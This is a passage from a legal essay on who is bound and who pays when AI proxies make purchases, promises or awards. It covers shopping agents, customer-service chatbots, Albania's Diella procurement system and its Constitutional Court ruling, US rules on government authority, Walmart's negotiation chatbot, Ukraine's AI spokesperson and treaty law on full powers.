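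The usual consumer protections might fit her case badly. The error rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act probably does not help, because her own software made the mistake. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but it defines unauthorised use as use by another "person". If Comet is a tool, she may have to treat the order as her own and rely on the shop's returns policy, or try to recover her loss from Perplexity.

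In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the decision means for users if Perplexity is not responsible. He recalls a copyright case in which a court held that customers who pressed a button, not the company that ran the recording service, had made the copies. But he also recalls that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which, as he understands it, supplied brokers with ticket-buying software and kept helping them use it. He expects courts to examine closely what a provider does for its users, and to hold the provider responsible once it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined. That would be fair to users, but neither they nor the people who deal with them could easily tell in advance who was responsible.

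### Who may have to pay

When a commitment fails, the counterparty's best claim is usually against the person or business in whose name the proxy made it. This is the user for a personal purchase, or the business that deployed the chatbot for customer service, as in the Air Canada case. The UN Model Law's rule on attribution supports the same conclusion.

The company that made the underlying model normally has no contract with the counterparty. The counterparty could try to sue it for negligence, but courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between parties with no contract. The timber supplier has lost money on a sale, without any injury or property damage. Product liability law has much the same gap. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software, but it compensates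 individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a business left with unwanted oak boards gets nothing.

A maker faces more legal risk if it vouches for the system. If it tells suppliers that its purchasing proxy cannot exceed a buyer's limit, and a supplier relies on that before cutting the boards, the supplier would have a misrepresentation claim much like Moffatt's. A maker that uses its own model to sell its own subscriptions is in the same position as any other seller.

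Several companies can be liable for one loss. Suppose a dealership's chatbot wrongly tells a customer in California that a warranty covers her gearbox, and she spends $10,000 on repairs because of it. The dealership had loaded an old warranty document, and the chatbot's maker had ignored reports that the system mixed up documents. If a court found both negligent, and accepted that the maker owed her a duty, she could collect the whole $10,000 from either. If the dealership paid her in full and the court put 70 per cent of the fault on it, it could recover $3,000 from the maker. She therefore needs only one defendant with money, which helps when the proxy has none.

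### How terms of service move the loss

The companies behind a proxy usually try to settle in advance how responsibility is divided. A software provider's terms may state that the customer is responsible for everything the system does, cap the provider's liability, and require the customer to reimburse the provider if an outsider sues. The provider may have accepted similar terms from the company that made the model.

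Say the furniture maker pays €100 a month for its purchasing proxy, and the provider's terms cap its liability at the last twelve months' fees. The proxy then overspends by €6,000 on the oak boards. Even if the provider was plainly at fault, it owes no more than €1,200, and the furniture maker bears the other €4,800.

None of this directly affects the supplier, which never agreed to the provider's terms. If the furniture maker is bound, it owes €22,000, however little it can recover from the provider. If the supplier has its own claim against the provider, the cap does not limit that claim. The provider would have to pay and then seek reimbursement from the furniture maker, and it would recover nothing if the furniture maker were bankrupt. The terms can still hurt the supplier indirectly, because a small company that cannot pass on a large loss is more likely to dispute the deal or to fail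 before it pays.

Amazon's terms, by contrast, govern the relationship between a shop and its customers. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, with a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". According to Constantin, Amazon also complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Amazon can enforce its conditions against customers because they have accepted them. To win a contract claim against Meta or Perplexity, it would have to show that the company had accepted them too.

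That claim can succeed. LinkedIn failed to use the federal hacking act to stop a company called hiQ from collecting public profiles, but later won on its user agreement. Ropes & Gray note that hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

Amazon has less reason than most sellers to worry about collecting payment, since it already has the customer's account and card. A label that identifies the proxy would still help Amazon, because a seller that knows software is placing an order can ask the customer to confirm an odd quantity before shipping it.

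### Blaming the software

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. This applies to the whole chain, from the model's maker to the business that offers it to customers.

They can still blame one another, because the statute lets a defendant present evidence of other people's fault. It also preserves other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. Defendants could use these defences to revive much of the forbidden argument. For example, a dealership barred from arguing that "the chatbot acted on its own" could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the chatbot would write. A court should be slow to accept this from a business that chose a system because it composes its own answers.

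The statute creates no new claim, so a customer must still prove negligence, misrepresentation or some other wrong, and it is unclear whether a broken promise alone counts as "harm". Giacomelli would still have had to explain his counteroffer. The statute would not have affected Colony's public defence, which rested on the court order.

Federal consumer law treats companies that blame their AI similarly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices without proving that the business meant to deceive. In September 2024, when the commission announced five cases involving AI, its then chair, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". But a customer cannot sue under the commission's statute, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2021 the commission has often been unable to go straight to court for refunds. The commission may be able to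 stop a company from repeating a false promise, while the customer who relied on it still has to bring her own claim.

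## Albania's AI minister: procurement and public authority

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, which is government buying from private companies. There is no sign that Diella has ever awarded a contract, and in 2026 the country's Constitutional Court decided that it holds no public office. Its status matters to suppliers because governments are harder to bind than companies. The timber supplier could rely on the apparent authority of the furniture maker's proxy, but a company that sells to the US government generally cannot rely on apparent authority.

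### From help desk to cabinet

Diella first appeared in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the government created it with Microsoft and that it helped people with about a million digital inquiries and documents.

bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) reported that Diella's new job would be to oversee all public procurement. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) described its main duty as "independently and objectively assessing each submission", and quoted Rama's promise of tenders that would be "100% free of corruption". Someone can still bribe the people who write the software's instructions, choose the scoring criteria or enter the bids, even though the software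 itself can't be bribed.

The legal documents gave Diella much less than the announcement did. President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September, which appointed Rama, also made him responsible for "the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, in the translation that Naharnet's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* quotes. A second decree, on 15 September, appointed the rest of the cabinet. Diella was not on the list of ministers, as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out. When journalists asked Begaj whether all this violated the constitution, he avoided calling Diella's role a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reports. His office explained only that the first decree gave the prime minister "a specific function", according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried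 Out?*

A week after the announcement, Rama used part of his own speaking time in parliament to play a video of Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress. The avatar's speech included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." In late October, Rama announced that each of the 83 Socialist members of parliament would get an AI assistant, and he called the assistants Diella's "children".

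There is little public evidence of Diella's procurement work. In October 2025 DW saw no evidence that Diella made decisions, and the government had released nothing about its training data, its code or who supervised it. Rama has since played down its role, saying "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!", according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. The Constitutional Court later described Diella as an instrument for processing data in tender procedures. Officials may therefore use it when they compare bids, but the government has not shown which tenders it worked on or how far officials followed its output.

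### The agency behind it

The National Agency for Information Society, which runs the state's computer systems, maintains Diella. In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors accused the agency's director and deputy director of rigging tenders, and a court placed both under house arrest. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (10 January 2026) goes further, calling Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* describes corruption investigations involving Diella's creators. There is no sign yet of a conviction.

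The prosecutors' accusations concern how officials at the agency awarded contracts. They don't show that anyone tampered with Diella, and no court has endorsed the journalist Sula's charge that the project itself was a cover. But the case undermines the main argument for an AI minister. If the agency that maintains the software also buys from private companies, its staff could have reasons to favour a bidder, and a losing bidder has no way to inspect any changes they made to the software.

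Shehu (2026) reported in February, in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, that the actor Anila Bisha is also suing the government over Diella's avatar. Bisha says she never agreed to let the government use her face and voice for it. The state made the avatar, so it was clear whom to sue.

### Why the Constitutional Court dismissed the challenge

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the two decrees that mentioned the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility that neither the constitution nor any statute provides for. The court considered the case from the written documents in May 2026 and dismissed it by a majority on 8 October.

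The court's statement that day, reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), began with a principle that seemed to favour the challengers. It said that using AI cannot change the constitutional and legal order for exercising public powers, or for responsibility and accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace any of these. The court derived this principle from the rule of law and noted that it had never dealt with AI before.

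The challengers lost because the court can hear only the types of case that the constitution lists in Article 131. It considered three:

- **Review of general rules.** The court can strike down acts that lay down general and abstract rules. These clauses addressed one person, the prime minister, and the court found that they did not by themselves create any new power or structure.
- **Disputes over powers.** The court can settle conflicts between branches of the state. It said that such a conflict can exist even if the bodies involved deny it, but that a fifth of the members of parliament could not bring this one. They were not a party to the conflict, and it had not directly harmed any power of theirs.
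- **Eligibility of officials.** The court can decide whether someone may hold a constitutional office, including that of minister. Whatever the decrees called Diella, it was not an official whose eligibility or appointment the court could check.

The full reasons, published on 9 November, are most detailed on the last point. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's description of the virtual minister as an AI program that is not a natural person, lacks legal capacity and has no rights of its own. It is not a ministry either, because a ministry is a legal person with an organisation, its own assets and responsibility for its own actions. The court also treated the creation of such a platform as part of the prime minister's powers, according to Aleksi's report for the public broadcaster, *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”,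 Kushtetuesja* (2026). On this view, the decrees instructed Rama to oversee something he already had the power to create.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the clauses down as unconstitutional. Their result has some merit. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) notes that the decrees remain in force, so official documents still refer to a virtual minister that, according to the Constitutional Court, is not a minister. The second ground also leaves few people able to object. The cabinet and parliament are the most likely to have lost powers to the president, but Rama leads the cabinet and his party controls parliament. JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) reports that the challengers had made this complaint about the president's interference.

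### Who answers for an award

The court was not ruling on a disputed contract, so it did not say who would be liable for one. But if, as the court reasoned, Diella has no public powers and cannot receive any, then it cannot award a contract, and an official who says that Diella chose the winner has not explained who made the decision.

Suppose an Albanian town invites bids for school desks. Diella gives a local workshop 92 points out of 100 and a larger factory 88. The town's officials sign with the workshop, and the factory then discovers that Diella overlooked a certificate that would have raised its score to 94. Under Albanian procurement law, the public body that runs the tender also awards the contract, so the factory should direct its complaint at the town. The town cannot blame the software. It could try to blame the prime minister, whom the decrees make responsible for Diella's functioning,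 but the principle that AI cannot transfer accountability suggests that the town still answers for its own award.

Rama's responsibility is mainly political. Parliament can question him about Diella's mistakes and could remove him over them, but neither would reimburse the factory for a lost contract. The decrees also don't specify what he must do if the system goes wrong, and they don't require him to test it, keep records of its scores or compensate anyone.

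Other Albanian rules do not fill the gap. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), two civil-society organisations, found that the existing instruments offered technical guidance but set no clear legal duties and had no mechanisms for oversight, liability or assessing effects on human rights. The government's methodology for using AI was not binding. Sokol Hazizaj, a lawyer quoted by DW, says that Albanian law does not define who is legally accountable for what an AI system does. The court's answer, that responsibility stays where it was before, is sound, but it works only if officials can explain their decision. If the town accepted Diella's ranking and kept no record of how the software reached it, the factory may never learn about the missing certificate.

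If Diella announces that the workshop has won, the workshop should still wait to buy wood until it has a contract signed by someone entitled to sign for the town. Under the court's reasoning, an announcement by software cannot add to anyone's powers.

### Why governments are harder to bind

American law has a much more developed rule on this, and it is harsh. The leading case is Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v Merrill, which the Supreme Court decided in 1947. The Merrill brothers, who farmed in Idaho, wanted to insure 460 acres of spring wheat with a company owned by the federal government. They told its local committee that 400 of those acres had been sown with winter wheat and then reseeded. The committee said the whole crop was insurable, and the company accepted their application. After a drought destroyed most of the wheat, the company refused to pay for the reseeded acres because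 its regulations did not cover them.

A private insurer would probably have had to pay, as the Idaho courts had decided. The Supreme Court ruled for the government by five votes to four. It held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent has exceeded his authority, even if the agent did not know the limits. The regulations had appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so the law treated the farmers as knowing them. Justice Frankfurter repeated an older saying that people "must turn square corners when they deal with the Government". In dissent, Justice Jackson saw no reason "why the square corners should constitute a one-way street", and thought it absurd to expect farmers to read the Federal Register.

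The rule also covers bad advice. In Office of Personnel Management v Richmond (1990), a retired Navy welder asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The office gave him an out-of-date answer and leaflet. He relied on them, earned too much and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover the money, because the constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as Congress has authorised, and an employee's mistake cannot change the law. Moffatt's position was similar, but Moffatt was dealing with an airline and won. If the same chatbot had given out wrong pension rules for a federal benefits office, a claimant who relied on them would probably have recovered nothing.

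Other legal systems have reached similar results. In Attorney-General for Ceylon v Silva (1953), a customs officer in what is now Sri Lanka auctioned steel plates that he believed nobody had claimed. They belonged to the Crown, which had already sold them to someone else. The Privy Council held that the buyer at the auction had no contract with the Crown, because the officer had no actual authority to sell the plates and could not give himself that authority by appearing to have it.

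A human official may offer less recourse than a private agent. In Dunn v Macdonald (1897), an English court held that an official who makes a contract for the Crown does not personally promise that he has authority to make it. Dunn had accepted a three-year post in Africa and lost it early. He sued the Crown and then the official who had hired him, and lost both times. Replacing such an official with software therefore removes less recourse than it did for the timber supplier, who could have sued a human buyer.

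The usual justification is that public money belongs to taxpayers, who have no practical control over what a clerk promises. If apparent authority were enough to bind the government, an official could spend money that the legislature had refused to provide, and a dishonest one could do so to benefit a friend. The argument is strong for a $50 million weapons contract negotiated by lawyers. It is weaker for a farmer or a small workshop that asked the right office and got the wrong answer, because the government trained the staff and wrote the rules. It is weaker still for an AI proxy, because the government can program the limits into the software and the supplier can't see them.

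### When software accepts a bid

Under US federal purchasing rules, only a contracting officer can normally commit the government to a purchase, and only within the limits of a written certificate of appointment, usually called a warrant. For example, a warrant might let its holder sign contracts of up to $250,000. Agencies must make these limits readily available, so a supplier can check them before it starts work.

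Under the rules, agencies must choose contracting officers for their experience, training, judgment and character. These criteria are plainly meant for human beings, and an AI proxy cannot hold a warrant.

Suppose a federal agency's proxy emails a furniture company, "We accept your bid of $180,000 for 600 desks." If a contracting officer with a sufficient warrant had already signed the award, the agency is bound, and the proxy only reported the officer's decision. If no officer knew about the bid, the agency is probably not bound, however official the email looked. The fact that the agency let the proxy run the whole tender does not help the company, although the same conduct by a private buyer would be good evidence of apparent authority.

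Treating the proxy as a tool also protects the supplier less in public procurement than in a deal with a private company. The supplier must still find a person behind the tool who had authority to do what it did. If the proxy accepted a bid of $310,000 for an officer whose warrant was limited to $250,000, the acceptance would fail even if the court treated it as though the officer had typed it himself.

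The hardest case arises when an officer tells the proxy to accept the lowest suitable bid under $200,000, and it accepts one for $180,000 overnight. The company could argue that the officer made the decision in advance and the software only carried it out. The government could answer that the officer had to judge personally whether the price was reasonable and whether the company could do the work, and that he judged neither. The company's case is stronger if the bids differed only in price, and weaker if the proxy had to weigh quality against cost, because the officer then left the real choice to software. No American court appears to have decided this question.

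A mistake can be expensive for the company. Suppose each desk costs $220 to make and sells for $300, and the company has built 200 of the 600 ordered when the agency announces that nobody authorised the order. The federal agency may owe nothing, whereas a private buyer that broke its contract would owe the $44,000 already spent plus the $48,000 profit expected on the full order, or $92,000, less whatever the finished desks sell for elsewhere.

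The company's best hope is ratification, in which an official with enough authority approves an unauthorised purchase afterwards. Federal rules generally allow this only if the government has received goods or some other benefit, the price is fair, money was available at the time, and the contract would otherwise have been proper. An official could approve $60,000 for the 200 desks if the agency had accepted delivery, but has little basis for approving a payment if they are still in the company's warehouse. A supplier should therefore ask for the contracting officer's name and signature before starting work.

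### How Walmart set the range first

Private companies have used AI proxies in procurement for years with much less legal difficulty. The best-documented example is Walmart's use of software from Pactum, a company founded in Estonia. Walmart's buyers had no time to bargain with all of its more than 100,000 suppliers, so about a fifth had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. On a contract worth $50,000 a year, a 3 per cent discount saves only $1,500, which may not cover the cost of a buyer's time.

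Remko van Hoek and colleagues described the project in Harvard Business Review in 2022. One of them worked for Walmart, so the account is partly the company's own. In a trial in Canada that began in 2021, Walmart invited 89 suppliers to negotiate with a chatbot. Walmart had already approved these suppliers, which sold it goods and services for its own use, such as equipment and fleet services. Before the chatbot contacted anyone, Walmart's staff decided what it could ask for, such as a discount or more time to pay, and what it could offer in return, such as longer notice before Walmart ended the contract. The supplier chose among these possibilities or made a counteroffer.

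Walmart had hoped to reach agreement with 20 per cent of the suppliers and reached it with 64 per cent, or about 57 of them. Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5 per cent on the spending involved and gained longer payment terms, averaging 35 days. After Walmart extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa, the chatbot closed deals with 68 per cent of the suppliers it approached, and the average saving rose to 3 per cent. In 2023 Walmart told Bloomberg that three out of four suppliers preferred negotiating with the software rather than a person.

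These are still the newest detailed figures for Walmart, and they come from an early, heavily scripted system. Walmart chose which suppliers to invite, and those who depend on it for business may hesitate to complain about its software. The results don't show that a current language model with wider discretion would do as well, or that the suppliers got a good deal.

A principal can remove most of the doubt about authority by approving a range of terms in advance. If Walmart's staff let the chatbot agree to payment within 30 to 60 days and a supplier accepts 45, someone with the power to agree to 45 days has already done so. The supplier can rely on the result without seeing the permitted range. If a fault made the chatbot offer payment in 20 days, the supplier would still have a good claim, because Walmart had sent it to the chatbot to negotiate payment terms. Walmart also has the money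 to pay and, unlike the chatbot, a reason to keep its word, because it will need suppliers next year.

A government could copy the method by having a contracting officer fix the range and sign each deal before the supplier starts work. Requiring a signature would reduce some of the speed that makes the software attractive. Without a signature, a federal supplier who got the 20-day offer would have to show that someone with a warrant had approved it.

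## Ukraine's AI spokesperson: who can commit a state

Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI-generated spokesperson called Victoria Shi on 1 May 2024, more than a year before Albania announced Diella. It only read statements that people had written, and the ministry has since stopped using it. But governments make some of their most important promises to each other in speeches and press statements, so a government that hears one from an avatar needs to know whether it is binding. The rules differ sharply from those under which the Merrill brothers lost. Between states, a foreign minister's spoken word can be enough to create a commitment, and a state can rarely escape one by pointing to limits in its own law.

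### A script, a face and a QR code

Victoria Shi's job was to comment on consular matters, such as accidents involving Ukrainians abroad, while Ukraine's foreign ministry kept a human spokesperson for everything else. The surname comes from the Ukrainian abbreviation for artificial intelligence. According to Odessa Journal's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs has introduced a digital persona*, the project team filmed and digitised the singer Rosalie Nombre, who took part without pay.

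The ministry's press service told the news agency AFP that "real people" wrote and checked the statements and that AI helped only with "the visual part", according to VOA's *Ukraine unveils AI-generated foreign ministry spokesperson*. The team modelled the avatar's voice as well as its face on Nombre. Ukrainian News Agency's *AI representative of Foreign Ministry reports that she was invented by Kuleba* quotes answers that the ministry published in the avatar's name, which list "reading official statements" among the tasks it would take over from staff. Quinn composed its own messages to Giacomelli, but Victoria Shi delivered statements that people had written, which made it closer to the fax machine in DeMott's comparison.

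To guard against forgeries, the ministry put a QR code in each video that opened the comment's text on its website. It told viewers not to trust a video if the code was missing or led anywhere else. The check works only if viewers compare the video with the page, because a forger could copy the code from a real video about a road accident into a fake one about passports, and it would still open a genuine ministry page. If the words match, viewers can be fairly sure that the ministry published them, unless someone has broken into the website. This is better evidence than the email address in the CSX case, because the ministry controls what appears on its site, while Recovery Express had not written the emails.

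The code proves where a statement came from, but not that whoever approved it had the power to commit Ukraine or intended to. A foreign ministry publishes condolences, travel advice and plans on the same website as its formal undertakings. If a page read "Ukraine will open a consulate in Gdynia next year", a Polish official who scanned the code would know that the ministry had announced this, but not whether the minister had seen the text or whether it was a promise to Poland or just news.

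The international rules on promises mainly protect other states, but most of the avatar's audience were individuals. A week before the launch, Ukraine had suspended consular services for men of fighting age living abroad. If a video had wrongly told them that they could still renew their passports, a man who relied on it would normally have had to seek a remedy under his own country's law, as did the retired welder who relied on the Navy's pension advice.

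The ministry published only 11 comments with Victoria Shi. The last, in October 2024, was about a road accident in Poland, according to dev.ua's *During the implementation of the project, it did not receive the expected*. Ukrainian News Agency's *AI did not work* reports that the ministry later said journalists had shown less interest than it expected and that it had spent no public money on the project. Dmytro Kuleba, the minister whose idea the project was, had left office the month before the last comment.

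### Reading, negotiating and consenting

An AI proxy could have three roles in diplomacy. It could read out a text that officials have settled, as Victoria Shi did. It could negotiate a text by proposing wording and trading concessions, much as Walmart's chatbot bargained over payment terms. Or it could express a state's consent to be bound, for instance by signing a treaty. Only consent creates the treaty obligation, so a government can reject a draft its diplomats spent years negotiating without breaking a promise.

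Governments mostly use AI for work that comes before any of these. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) lists drafting speeches, analysing videos of UN Security Council debates, sorting consular emails and looking for early signs of conflict. In May 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, revealed that he had built a searchable "second brain" from transcripts, speeches and other material, but added that "you cannot delegate accountability", according to The Star's *Can AI broker peace?*. These uses help a person prepare what to say, and a speech drafted by AI is still the minister's once he gives it.

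Foreign ministries and other government departments also use AI for everyday tasks, from border control to issuing visas, according to Global Challenges' *Diplomatic Relations, Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Threats* (2025). A visa decision can greatly affect the traveller, but it is not a promise to the traveller's government.

The US State Department uses AI to translate and summarise documents. Translation is closer to the second role than it may seem, because a treaty signed in two languages is normally equally authoritative in both. If software changed "shall" to "may" in one version and nobody noticed before the signing, the two governments could later disagree about whether they had agreed to anything. A human negotiator would still have accepted the text, including wording he had not chosen.

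Using AI to rehearse a negotiation is different from letting it conduct one. Slunkin writes that AI can simulate negotiations, and Pérez-Hernández, in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, suggests that diplomats test proposed wording on AI systems that imitate other delegations. Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat who has built simulated embassies, thinks three diplomats with good AI systems could do work that once needed fifteen. His proposal leaves political judgment and accountability with the diplomats. There is no public sign that any government has let an AI proxy bargain with another government on its own, let alone consent to a treaty.

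### Full powers

Like the timber supplier, a state about to sign a treaty must decide whether the person it is dealing with can commit the other state. Diplomats solved this problem long ago with full powers, a document in which a state names the person or persons who may act for it. Under Article 7 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a person represents a state in adopting a treaty's text or consenting to it if he produces full powers. He doesn't need them if the practice of the states concerned, or other circumstances, show that they meant to accept him anyway.

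Some officials need no document because of the office they hold. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do everything needed to conclude a treaty. An ambassador can adopt the text of a treaty with the country where he serves, and a delegate to an international conference can adopt a text there, but neither can consent to the treaty without full powers. An ambassador who has spent two years negotiating fishing rights may therefore have to ask his capital for that document before he can sign the agreement.

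Hutchinson, in *The Juridical Nature of Article 7 of the Vienna Convention*, describes how the drafters moved from specifying what papers officials had to show to specifying when the other government could safely rely on an official. In its commentary, the United Nations International Law Commission, the expert body that prepared the Convention, calls full powers the "fundamental safeguard" but notes that states often don't ask for them in less formal treaties.

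Under Article 8, an act by someone who had no authority to represent a state has no legal effect unless that state later confirms it. In 1908 the American envoy to Romania signed two conventions without proper authority. His government had given him none for one of them, and he had obtained full powers for the other by leading it to believe he was signing a quite different treaty. In 1951 a delegate signed a convention on the names of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, although apparently only Norway had authorised him. All three treaties still needed formal approval, and the governments gave it.

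If an impostor signs a treaty, the state can also confirm it by conduct, such as by demanding the treaty's benefits. Agency lawyers call this ratification, but treaty lawyers use that word for the formal act by which a state consents to a treaty, often after its parliament has approved it.

The Convention sets no deadline for confirming an unauthorised act, so a government whose AI proxy had "signed" a gas supply treaty could wait to see how gas prices moved before deciding whether to confirm it. The other state could reduce this risk by asking for confirmation at once and refusing to deliver gas until it arrived.

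### Limits the other side cannot see

The Convention protects the other side much better when a state's representative had authority but exceeded it. Suppose a coastal state gives its envoy full powers to sign a fisheries treaty with a neighbour and privately tells him to insist on a yearly quota of at least 20,000 tonnes for its own boats. He agrees to 15,000. Under Article 47, the coastal state cannot use his instructions to escape the treaty unless it told the neighbour about the limit before he consented. The singer in Kidd v Thomas A. Edison won for a similar reason.

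Article 46 applies when the limit comes from a state's own law on who may conclude treaties. The state can rely on that law only if the rule was of fundamental importance and the violation was "manifest", meaning obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith. Few states can meet this test. Nigeria tried in a boundary dispute with Cameroon, which the International Court of Justice decided in 2002. Its head of state had signed a declaration on the maritime boundary in 1975, and Nigeria argued that its constitution had required the approval of the Supreme Military Council. The court ruled that the declaration bound Nigeria. It said that states have no general duty to follow each other's constitutional law, and that limits on a head of state's power are not manifest unless the state has at least publicised them properly.

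That rule would have helped the Merrill brothers, whom American law treated as knowing the regulations. One reason for the difference is that a state cannot use its own law to excuse its failure to perform a treaty. If it could, it could release itself from any treaty by passing a statute. Under Article 45, a state also loses its right to object under either of those articles if it learns that its envoy broke the rules and carries on as though the treaty were valid.

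Suppose the coastal state sends an AI proxy to the fisheries talks with the same secret minimum, and the proxy accepts 15,000 tonnes. Without relying on Article 47, the state could argue that software is not a person and so never represented it, which would leave the acceptance without effect under Article 8. A state that wanted to be able to disown a deal would therefore do better to send the proxy than the envoy, unless "person" in Article 7 can include software.

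### Whether software can be a "person"

An AI spokesperson probably cannot commit a state to a treaty. Hutchinson observed in 1996 that Article 7 is the only article in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that connects treaties to human actions, and that states can act only through human beings. He was not writing about AI, but Articles 50 and 51 support his view. Article 50 lets a state escape a treaty if another state corrupted its representative, and Article 51 deals with "acts or threats directed against him". Both assume a representative who wants money or fears harm. Neither clearly covers a government hacking the other side's negotiating software, although Article 49, on fraud, might.

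The masculine pronoun in Article 7 proves little, because a second convention, drawn up in 1986 for treaties with international organisations, replaced "he produces" with "that person produces" in the same rule. But it kept the word "person", whose ordinary meaning does not easily cover a computer program. The Ninth Circuit made the same distinction when it held that Comet's Assistant was a tool, though it was interpreting an American statute.

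The best counterargument is that states can make treaties in almost any way they like. Article 11 lets them express consent by signature, ratification and several other methods, "or by any other means if so agreed". If two governments agree to count a computer's message as consent, there is little legal reason to stop them.

They can do this without treating the computer as a person. Suppose the coastal state and its neighbour sign a treaty under which their two fisheries systems will set the quota each January, somewhere between 15,000 and 20,000 tonnes. The systems settle on 17,300. That figure binds both states because the ministers who signed the treaty accepted every figure in the range. If the systems settled on 12,000, which is outside the range, neither state would have agreed to it. Walmart used its chatbot in the same way, with its buyers in the ministers' role.

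The case would be harder if the coastal state's foreign minister had signed a document giving full powers to a named AI system. The neighbour could argue that the minister, who needs no full powers himself, signed the document, and that his state cannot in good faith deny the system's authority after benefiting from the talks. The coastal state would answer that the Convention lets it designate only a person. The neighbour has the fairer argument, but no international court has decided such a question, and a careful government would ask for a human signature.

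Treaty law already lets negotiators finish a text without committing their governments. A representative can sign *ad referendum*, referring the text back to the capital. Under Article 12, this counts as a full signature only if the state confirms it. An AI proxy could negotiate the fisheries treaty overnight, a diplomat could sign *ad referendum* in the morning, and the foreign ministry could take a month to study the result.

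If the proxy itself signed the text, the legal result under Article 8 would be much the same, since the signature would not bind the state until the state confirmed it. But when a signature is marked *ad referendum*, the neighbour knows not to scrap any boats yet, much as a notice beside Quinn's price would have shown that a manager still had to approve it.

Signature subject to ratification gives the neighbour slightly more protection. Under Article 18, a state that has signed in this way must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. The coastal state could still decline to ratify the fisheries treaty, but it could not deplete the fish stocks while deciding.

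### When a spoken statement binds a state

A state can also bind itself without a treaty. In July 1919 a Danish diplomat told Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark would not oppose Norway's claim to Spitsbergen and hoped Norway would make no difficulties about Danish sovereignty over all of Greenland. Eight days later Ihlen replied orally that his government would not make any difficulties. In 1931 Norway proclaimed its occupation of part of eastern Greenland, and Denmark sued.

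The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, ruled for Denmark in 1933, relying partly on Ihlen's answer. It considered it "beyond all dispute" that the reply bound Norway, because the foreign minister had given it on behalf of his government, at a foreign diplomat's request, on a matter within his field. The United Nations commentary cites the case as recognizing a foreign minister's special position. One judge, Dionisio Anzilotti, dissented on other points but agreed that Ihlen's words were binding. He added that Denmark did not have to consider whether Norwegian law allowed Ihlen to say them, because Ihlen was responsible for getting any approval he needed before he answered.

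Ihlen's reply was part of an exchange, since Norway wanted Spitsbergen. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice went further and found that France had made a promise without being offered anything in return. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president, foreign minister and defence minister said publicly, including at press conferences and once on television, that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last.

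The court held by nine votes to six that the statements bound France and that the dispute was therefore over. It said that a public statement can create a legal obligation if the state intends to be bound, even if nobody accepts it or gives anything in return. Laura Mack would have had a much easier argument with her landlord under such a rule, because she would not have needed to show consideration.

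It is less clear that France intended to bind itself. Australia and New Zealand had complained that the statements fell short of a firm undertaking, and one of the dissenting judges, Federico de Castro, thought they were political rather than legal. Governments often announce policies and need to be able to change them. If courts are too quick to treat these announcements as binding promises, ministers may say less.

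Later rulings were more cautious. In 1986 the court considered a 1975 interview in which Mali's president said his country would respect a commission's decision on its border with what is now Burkina Faso, even if the line ran through Mali's capital. The court found no binding promise, partly because the two countries could easily have made a formal agreement. In 2006 it considered a statement by Rwanda's justice minister that her country would shortly withdraw its remaining reservations to human rights treaties. The court accepted that a justice minister could commit the state on matters within her field, but found the statement too vague to be binding because it gave no timetable.

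The International Law Commission summarised these rules the same year in ten Guiding Principles. They are not a treaty, but they are the usual starting point. The main tests for a declaration are these:

- The state made it publicly and showed that it meant to be bound. The content, the circumstances and other states' reactions are all evidence of this.
- It came from an authority with the power to make it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that power, and others may have it within their own fields.
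- Its terms were clear and specific. Courts resolve doubts in favour of the state that made it.

The declaration can be spoken or written. Once it binds, the state cannot revoke it arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on how far others have relied on the declaration.

### An assurance about fishing boats

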